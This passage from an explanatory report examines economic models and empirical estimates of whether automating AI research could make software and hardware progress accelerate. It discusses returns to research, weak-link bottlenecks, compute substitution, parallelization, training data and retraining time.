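Both the threshold and the six years also depend on the assumption that tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, a standard equation in economics in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. If AI does a tenth of a research team's work, doubling the number of AI workers raises the team's output by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7 per cent. Each further doubling adds another 7 per cent, even the twentieth, which gives the team about a million times as many AI workers as at the start. Under this assumption, people never become a bottleneck, even though they still do nine tenths of the tasks.

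Aghion and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that this assumption allows a singularity without full automation. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and the self-feedback of ideas is 0.5. Growth then becomes explosive if a 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas raises output by more than half a per cent. They treated this case as an illustration and preferred an elasticity below 1 for the rest of their analysis. They pointed out that if the elasticity were above 1, accumulating machines would be enough for explosive growth even without further automation, which is hard to reconcile with two centuries of fairly steady growth.

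### Forethought's probabilities for each loop

A year before the NBER paper, Forethought had estimated how likely acceleration would be once AI had taken over the relevant work completely.

| What AI improves | Probability of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% |
| Chip technology only | about 65% |
| Chip production only | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
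| All three | about 90% |

The software estimate is the least certain because r appears to be close to 1. Forethought's central figure is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 5, which counts all inputs to hardware research. It assumes that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, which reduces r to about 3. It then raises r to 6.8, because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, and lowers it to about 4, because the easiest improvements will already have been made. An r of 4 would be far above the threshold, but the probability is only 65 per cent because many experts think current chip technology is approaching its physical limits, and historical averages cannot be used to predict how soon returns will collapse near such a limit.

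Chip production has the strongest case because it involves making more of something that already works. If robots can do every job in building a chip factory, including building more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, which keeps the growth rate constant. Any improvement in the robots then raises it. The 80 per cent figure therefore depends on robots that do not yet exist. Scarce raw materials could also slow growth, but in the past new extraction methods and substitutes have more than made up for scarcity.

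The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. If the first two loops had independent chances of 50 and 65 per cent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5 per cent, even before counting cases where they are strong enough only together. Forethought gives 75 per cent because the same fact could weaken both. For example, if extra compute doesn't produce much more intelligence, neither better chips nor more chips will help much. If research depends mainly on something other than intelligence, all three loops are weak.

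These are rough judgements about what is technically possible. They leave out regulation, public opposition and other human obstacles, and Forethought says the overall probabilities would be lower if those were included.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The main objection to such models is that tasks are often much harder to replace than the Cobb–Douglas equation assumes. In their preferred model, Aghion and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution below 1, which makes every task essential. They note that since the Second World War, computers have become about a hundred billion times faster, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. If an economy needs both, the slow improvement in power plants will eventually set its pace of growth.

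Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that limit output even when other tasks get much faster. Someone with a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate economic growth, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

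Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much difference this makes. They imagine machines that become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of all spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises to

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its old level. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. Work that people could do remotely on a computer might account for a third, by the authors' rough assumption.

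| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite productivity in software | Gain from infinite productivity in all remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The paper uses an elasticity of 0.3, which gives less than 1 per cent for software and a little under 20 per cent for remote work. Davidson and colleagues use the value in the last row. Much of the difference between a slow acceleration and a singularity in six years therefore comes from the choice of elasticity.

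The table leaves out the machines' effect on research. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligent AI that is unlimited in cognitive work but not in physical work. Because production needs both, the AI's direct effect on output would be modest. But it could also look for ways to improve physical work, such as by designing better robots, and if it succeeded quickly enough, the weak links would disappear too. This is the same kind of cross-link as from software to chips. They add that the AI might not succeed because there may be few good ideas left to find, just as a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond".

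### How fast automation would have to spread

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which better technology leads to more automation, which raises output and pays for more research. In their first scenario, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950. Growth accelerates, but so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at today's growth rate. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no visible difference for the next 75 years.

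In the second scenario, machines in the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent in 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The combined strength of the feedback is about 2, twice the threshold, compared with 0.95 in the first scenario. Weak links still delay the explosion by decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13 per cent growth for 2040 in the fastest scenario but argues that this is too slow. It predicts at least 30 per cent by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than the model allows.

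Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. They call the effect "endogenous dampening" because the growth that AI workers cause fades as those workers become abundant. But they argue that the set of tasks AI can do will grow, and that if it grows fast enough, the bottlenecks will shrink before they can stop the acceleration.

The model that Jones and Tonetti use gives an idea of what "fast enough" means. They estimate that people did 67 per cent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023, so the human share has shrunk by about 1.7 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a stable division of income between workers and owners of machines, output rises by about 1.4 per cent each time the human share falls by 1 per cent, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. At the historical pace, this adds about 2.4 percentage points to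 annual growth. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, it would add around 15 points.

In the 2017 model of Aghion and colleagues, an economy that automates the same fraction of its remaining tasks every year grows fast but at a steady rate. Workers can continue to earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks approaches zero. For growth to keep accelerating, the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year has to rise. If the share of tasks done by humans fell from 20 to 18 per cent in one year, a drop of one tenth, it would have to fall below 16.2 per cent in the next.

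This can't continue if some tasks are never automated. Suppose the last 5 per cent of tasks, measured by spending, always need a person, as caring for a confused patient at night might. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in the other 95 per cent would multiply output only about 3.6 times. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. This argument is weaker for AI research, where companies need only the result and nobody values having a person do the work for its own sake.

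Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the weak-link simulation could not have shown recursive self-improvement even if it were coming. The simulation has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so AI cannot improve faster than everything else and then speed up its own research. It also spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at their bottlenecks. The network model of Davidson and colleagues addresses the first objection by giving AI software its own sector.

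The slow scenario also rests on weak data. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over since 1950, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". Across American business, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

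## The historical record of efficiency gains and research effort

Economists estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grew by 20 per cent a year and effort by 10 per cent, r is 2. In Jones's model, this gives the exact value only during steady growth. For example, a team that stays the same size for ten years still finds improvements, so dividing by its growth rate of zero would make r infinite. A company that triples its staff in a month would seem to have an r near zero, because the new people haven't had time to find anything.

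Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and suggest it only for rough estimates. They show that it can also work without steady growth, as long as research effort keeps rising and adding researchers doesn't make each one too much less productive.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known measurements of research effort come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They measured the effort behind it by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired (described in an earlier version of the study, Bloom,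 Jones and colleagues, 2017). This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace, so each researcher in 2014 added only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971.

For chips, r is about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, even though ideas became much harder to find. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times (an 18-fold increase), while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times (a roughly three-million-fold increase). If research effort had risen in step with the number of transistors, it would have grown far more than Moore's law required.

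The figure also depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | about 7 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | about 5 |
| A broader measure | 26-fold | about 4.5 |
| Intel's semiconductor research only | 347-fold | about 2.5 |

Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so its research spending grew much faster than the industry's. Measuring AI research by the staff of a few young companies similarly risks overstating the growth of research effort, which would make r look too low.

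In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth has not sped up. Erdil and colleagues use the same data for 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which puts r at about 0.27. In farming, the growth in seed yields per researcher fell by about 5 per cent a year, and Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research on cancer and heart disease. They also found that research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the individual companies they studied. They acknowledge that they may have missed some early research, which would exaggerate the growth in effort.

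A fixed number of researchers has not sustained exponential growth in the fields studied, and there is little reason to expect it to do so in AI. But whether r is above 1 varies by field, so we can't infer its value for AI algorithms from its value for chips or crops.

In the US data, productivity and the number of researchers rose together so smoothly (their correlation is 0.974) that it is almost impossible to separate λ, the exponent for crowding, from β, the exponent for harder ideas. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for this purpose. The ratio λ/β, which is r, is easier to estimate, but the speed of any acceleration also depends on λ. In one statistical test, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

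### How fast AI algorithms have improved

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance and record how much compute the best method needs to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that had set a record in 2012. By 2019, training a network to that accuracy took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

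They warned that 44-fold could be a severe underestimate, because the count starts only when a model first reaches the target. Matching AlexNet with 1990s methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute, and the measure leaves out all the progress between those methods and AlexNet. Efficiency on a task may therefore improve fastest before any model can do it.

Language models come in many sizes and their developers rarely aim at the same target, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured progress statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using results from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated how performance depends on a model's size and training data, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, the source of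 the commonly quoted threefold gain a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the part of growth that measured inputs can't explain. In both cases, anything missing from the measured inputs counts as progress. If developers train a model on cleaner text, for example, it looks more efficient even if its algorithm hasn't changed. Models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. One reanalysis suggests that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain about tenfold.

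Recent estimates of efficiency gains are meant to cover all stages of training, including the later ones in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.5-fold a year by Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and one of tenfold a year by Ho (2026). The gap is wide partly because companies have published little about how much compute their models have used since 2024. Progress in pretraining alone seems to have continued at close to the older pace. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

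Neither kind of estimate includes everything that makes a model more useful. The move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have been worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. But these models also need much more compute to run, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run fewer of them.

### Gains that depend on scale

Describing algorithmic progress with a yearly rate assumes that it multiplies efficiency equally for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training their own models. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting the model's parameters during training, and measured how much more compute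 the model needed to reach the same performance.

Most of these components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team didn't test, the total for small models stays below 100-fold, compared with the statistical estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

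The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continues at larger scales, the gap is about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and several hundredfold for those of 2023, so developers with more compute gain more from using the transformer.

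A change in how compute is divided between model size and training data also helped large models more than small ones. In 2020, researchers recommended using extra compute mostly for bigger models and only secondarily for more data. In 2022, others showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2022 recommendation instead of the earlier one makes almost no difference for a small model, but it improves efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

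| Change | Gain at 2023 training budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The total gain works out to a factor of 2.1 a year, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of it, measured in doublings. For a training run of only 10^16 calculations, about a millionth of a 2023 compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved 20-fold, compared with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone gives in ten years.

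A measured rate of progress can therefore be high even when researchers are finding nothing new. Suppose a company adopts the "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word, and then trains the same type of model on more compute every year. The model's efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Both calculations are correct, but only the second compares the model with what developers would otherwise use today.

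These results conflict with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which also looked for gains that grow with scale but found them negligible. A version of its statistical model that explained progress only through such gains predicted performance about as well as one with no algorithmic progress at all. An advantage of the experiments is that the team controlled what differed between models. But their largest transformer had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the figures for 2023 extrapolate from these small models to about a million times more compute.

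The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Developers spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap. Even if the measured difference in scaling is off by a quarter, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so the conclusion that scale matters is more secure than the figure of 352. The experiments did not cover changes in training data or any methods introduced after 2023.

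### What this means for a loop on fixed chips

If better algorithms save more compute at larger scale, some past efficiency gains came from buying more chips. Researchers invented the transformer once, but its advantage kept growing as companies trained larger models. A software loop with a fixed number of chips would lose this gain. If half of past doublings in efficiency came from greater scale, a historical r of 1.2 would correspond to 0.6 on fixed chips.

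Finding new algorithms could become harder too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works very well at large scale may look only slightly better than existing methods in a small experiment, or may even look worse. Researchers who can't run a large experiment might discard the method.

But the past may be a poor guide if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, developers favoured such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. Academic groups, which have fewer chips, already do some work on getting more out of small training runs. Training compute grew throughout the period these studies cover, so the record cannot show how many improvements of this kind companies have overlooked.

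### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software, using more elaborate statistical methods than the naive one. Their data for chess come from Stockfish, a free program whose developers test every new version against older ones. They treat greater playing strength as greater efficiency, because a weaker program could play as well with more time. A gain of 100 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, counts as roughly a doubling of efficiency. Stockfish's efficiency rose fairly steadily from 2013 to 2024, with one large jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

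Forethought collects the central estimates.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a game) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision (compute needed for training) | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For computer vision, which Forethought considers the most relevant to advanced AI, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

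For comparison, Forethought considers algorithms of every kind. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. This figure is very rough, since most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm. The gains also varied widely, and nearly half the families hardly improved at all.

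Forethought then adjusts these estimates for AI. Developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools or making them run faster, and these gains multiply the gains from training. This might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly don't capture, might double it again. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4. If the number of chips is fixed, the estimate falls to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers could not keep running more and larger experiments.

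Each of these adjustments is a judgement and could move r by more than 0.4, the gap between the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and the threshold of 1. The historical data narrow the plausible range but don't establish whether r for AI is above or below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler calculation to get an r near 1. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They assume research effort triples every year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, r is exactly 1. The other rates of algorithmic progress give very different values of r.

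| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, with gains that depend on scale | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Pretraining, statistical estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth rate of effort matters just as much. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.6.

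### Problems with inferring r from history

For language models, researchers have an average rate of progress over about a decade, but no reliable figure for each year. They therefore have to assume that progress was steady, and dividing the growth rates requires the same assumption. If reasoning models caused a jump in efficiency, or if progress had already begun to speed up, the average would not show it.

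It is also unclear what to count as research effort. For chess programs, it could be the few people who work on the best ones or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Ideas also cross from one field to another. Computer vision researchers developed the shortcuts between layers that transformers use, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the work behind transformers. If the wider research community grew more slowly than the companies in the count, the true r is higher than the estimate.

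The correct measure of research effort should predict progress best, but Erdil and colleagues found that it is often impossible to show that any measure predicts progress better than a model that ignores effort.

Another difficulty is that AI companies bought more chips as they hired more people, so the historical data can't show how much each contributed. If extra experiments produced most of the discoveries, r describes the return to people and chips combined. This affects the software loop most directly, because adding AI researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed would increase only research labor.

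Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their spending sensibly, a 1 per cent increase in labour then raises research effort by about a third of a per cent. If this stayed true however many AI researchers a company added, doubling their number would multiply effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 per cent, and the r that matters for the loop would be a third of the historical one. The estimate for computer vision would fall from 1.4 to about 0.5. Of the five software fields, only the programs for logic problems would stay above 1. This rough calculation uses the Cobb–Douglas form, and r would fall further if the elasticity of substitution were below 1.

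Finally, the estimates come from periods when research effort grew slowly and fairly steadily. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, it grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the US economy and by nearly 7 per cent a year in semiconductors. A company that can copy AI researchers could multiply its research labour many times over within months, and no historical series contains a comparable increase. Something similar may have begun, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

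## Evidence on bottlenecks in AI research

A company that could suddenly run a hundred times as many AI researchers would not necessarily improve its models a hundred times as fast, because the researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, a way to divide up the work, good training data, and time to train each new model. Any of these could hold back the software loop even if historical estimates put r above 1.

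### Experimental compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' work. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies used more of it per employee. The size of that response gives the elasticity of substitution. If compute halves in price relative to wages and companies use twice as much per employee, the elasticity is 1. If they use four times as much, it is 2, and if they use no more than before, it is 0.

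The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, so compute per employee rises about sixfold each time the relative price of compute halves. With an elasticity this high, a company with plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

But because small tests can be misleading, experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If the price of compute halves while the largest models come to need eight times as much, an experiment at a hundredth of the largest model's size costs four times as much as before. In the data, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted their spending from staff to compute, so they probably couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't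 allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Both estimates use the same companies and years. They disagree because one assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and how they calculated compute prices.

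| Data used | Elasticity, counting raw compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but with different compute prices the raw-compute estimate of the elasticity falls below 1, the threshold that matters for acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, the software loop accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort counts, which makes the condition harder to meet. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute caps research effort, and acceleration could continue only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case even a fixed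 team of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

An elasticity slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still leaves room for a large growth spurt. The formula that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links in the economy also applies to AI research. If researchers account for a third of research costs, an unlimited number of AI researchers would multiply research effort by only 1.5 with an elasticity of 0.5, but by 38 with an elasticity of 0.9.

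It is hard to choose between the two versions. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the elasticity drastically, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the data for the near-frontier version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. In the past, compute became cheap and companies used it in place of labour. In the software loop, AI labour would become cheap and would have to replace compute, and the equation assumes that the elasticity is the same in both cases.

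### How companies divide their compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides better figures on research compute. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training the companies' released models from the amount of computation and the rental price of chips, and compared the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

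| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. For OpenAI, this spending was more than nine times the cost of the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one third. An error of the same size every year would not affect their elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time would.

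These figures are shares of spending. Final training probably accounts for a larger share of the calculations, because chips often sit idle during research while a team fixes a bug or waits for the next run. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain because one video model may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model's family, the company's share would be about 12 per cent.

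MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research compute on something other than final training, even though companies that trail the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. This suggests that experiments are hard to avoid, but it doesn't show whether many more researchers could have managed with fewer experiments.

Forethought argues that AI researchers could make progress despite limited compute. They might learn what they need from small tests, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also find bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as better prompts or better software around a finished model. If more efficient algorithms made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every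 researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

Some of these savings can happen only once. If bugs and poor designs waste half of all experiments, eliminating that waste can at most double the number of useful ones. Small tests also help less than they seem to if they must always be a thousandth the size of the largest model, because they then grow whenever the model does. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't change this ratio, since they make the largest models and the experiments more powerful by the same factor. To get more and more information from the same chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

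### Many researchers at once

Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last and takes a day to plan and a day to run. One researcher finishes in 20 days. A thousand researchers can consider more ideas at every step, but they also need about 20 days. A single researcher who thinks ten times faster needs 11. To finish in less than ten days, the team would need faster experiments.

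The usual growth models put no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.6, a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times as fast and finish a year's research in a little over two hours. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

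According to Trammell, the amount of research a field can use at once depends on its "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on the same project. Effective research effort is then limited by the number of researchers or the number these tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller.

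In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers and made efficiency grow 7 per cent faster. If coordination limits progress more than the number of researchers does, whether growth accelerates depends on how much each doubling increases the number who can usefully work at once.

| Increase in usable researchers | Change in the growth rate of efficiency |
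|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 7% faster |
| 1.9-fold | 4% faster |
| 1.78-fold | none |
| 1.5-fold | 10% slower |

The returns to research are 1.2 in every row. Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips would still require an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical data contain little information about what happens when researchers are plentiful but coordination is scarce.

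AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, need no training period, and can share code and experiment records directly. Trammell expects the number of researchers that can work together to jump when AI takes over from people. But there would still be a limit after that jump, and coordination tools would have to keep improving to raise it further.

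A company could also use better algorithms to make each AI researcher smarter or faster, instead of running more of them. Trammell accepts that this would speed up research without facing the same limit. Copies of one model also lack variety. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. With further work on training, AI teams might eventually become more varied than human ones.

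### Training data

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency also count savings from better data, so Epoch AI says the term "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data account for most of the gain in recent years. One example is Qwen3, a Chinese language model from 2025 with almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. These include huge numbers of artificial math and programming problems, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

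Much of the improvement has come from people. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and record how they solve them. They also buy copies of popular websites where AI agents can practise. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, each earn around $1 billion a year in revenue.

Millidge based the argument on experience in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time. Small experiments of this kind have since suggested that better data has contributed more than better model designs to progress in pretraining. The difference may be smaller in the largest models, which have more capacity to learn from messy text.

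If human experts supplied much of the past progress, AI systems might not be able to continue it alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this objection and finds little reason to worry about the amount of data, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and more efficient training needs less data to reach the same capability. Data quality is a harder problem, because companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text or by copying what skilled people can already do. Once the data are as good as the best human work, AI has to produce something better.

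AI systems can generate data for further training in at least two ways. A company can have a model work on a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach equally good answers more quickly. Or it can set problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and reward the model whenever it succeeds. This second method, usually called reinforcement learning, already produces some data that is better than what humans produce. Both methods take compute, and checking a choice of research direction is much harder than checking a mathematical proof.

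New ideas also lack the large human literature that old ones have. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invented a replacement, a few papers would not be enough to teach it to current models, which need far more examples than people do. The AI would have to write many varied examples, and models often learn less well from artificial text than from human text. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax" and thinks it could temporarily push AI back below human level at the newest kinds of research.

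Forethought still expects progress to keep accelerating, because it assumes that the slowdown is about the same proportion at every step. If three steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each step is still shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

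The acceleration depends on the handicap staying constant. If the three steps instead took 10, 50 and 100 per cent longer, they would last 13.2, 13.5 and 13.5 months, and the acceleration would disappear. This could happen if each new idea was further from anything people had written about, or if good answers became harder to check. Forethought gives one reason to doubt a large effect. Data in many areas are already close to the level of the best human work. If progress there has not slowed, which Forethought considers plausible but does not show, the ceiling matters little.

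A shortage of training data could also delay AI taking over research. Code is plentiful, but there is much less material that shows good judgement about research. AI companies might have to record their own researchers' screens or build practice tasks for each part of the job. They have an advantage over anyone trying to automate other work, because they can watch AI fail at AI research every day and adjust the training.

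### Training time

In early 2025, companies needed about three months to train a leading model. If every improvement had to wait for a full training run, the feedback loop could complete only about four cycles a year. Epoch AI notes that even a company that immediately learned a rival's methods would need perhaps three months to train a model with them.

Forethought suggests several ways to avoid retraining. Researchers can improve prompts, give a model better tools, briefly train it further, or make it cheaper to run, and they can use these improvements almost immediately. They might also learn to change parts of an existing model directly. In principle, AI researchers could find designs that need no long training, though nobody knows how to build a powerful system that way.

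If full training runs remain necessary, companies can still use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them, as long as the chips can share the work well. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much this would slow the acceleration. It assumes that efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In the more gradual example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the number of doublings would rise from ten to eleven.

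The note's simulations show much longer delays. The simulations start when AI has just taken over all AI research and end when capability in the model becomes infinite.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

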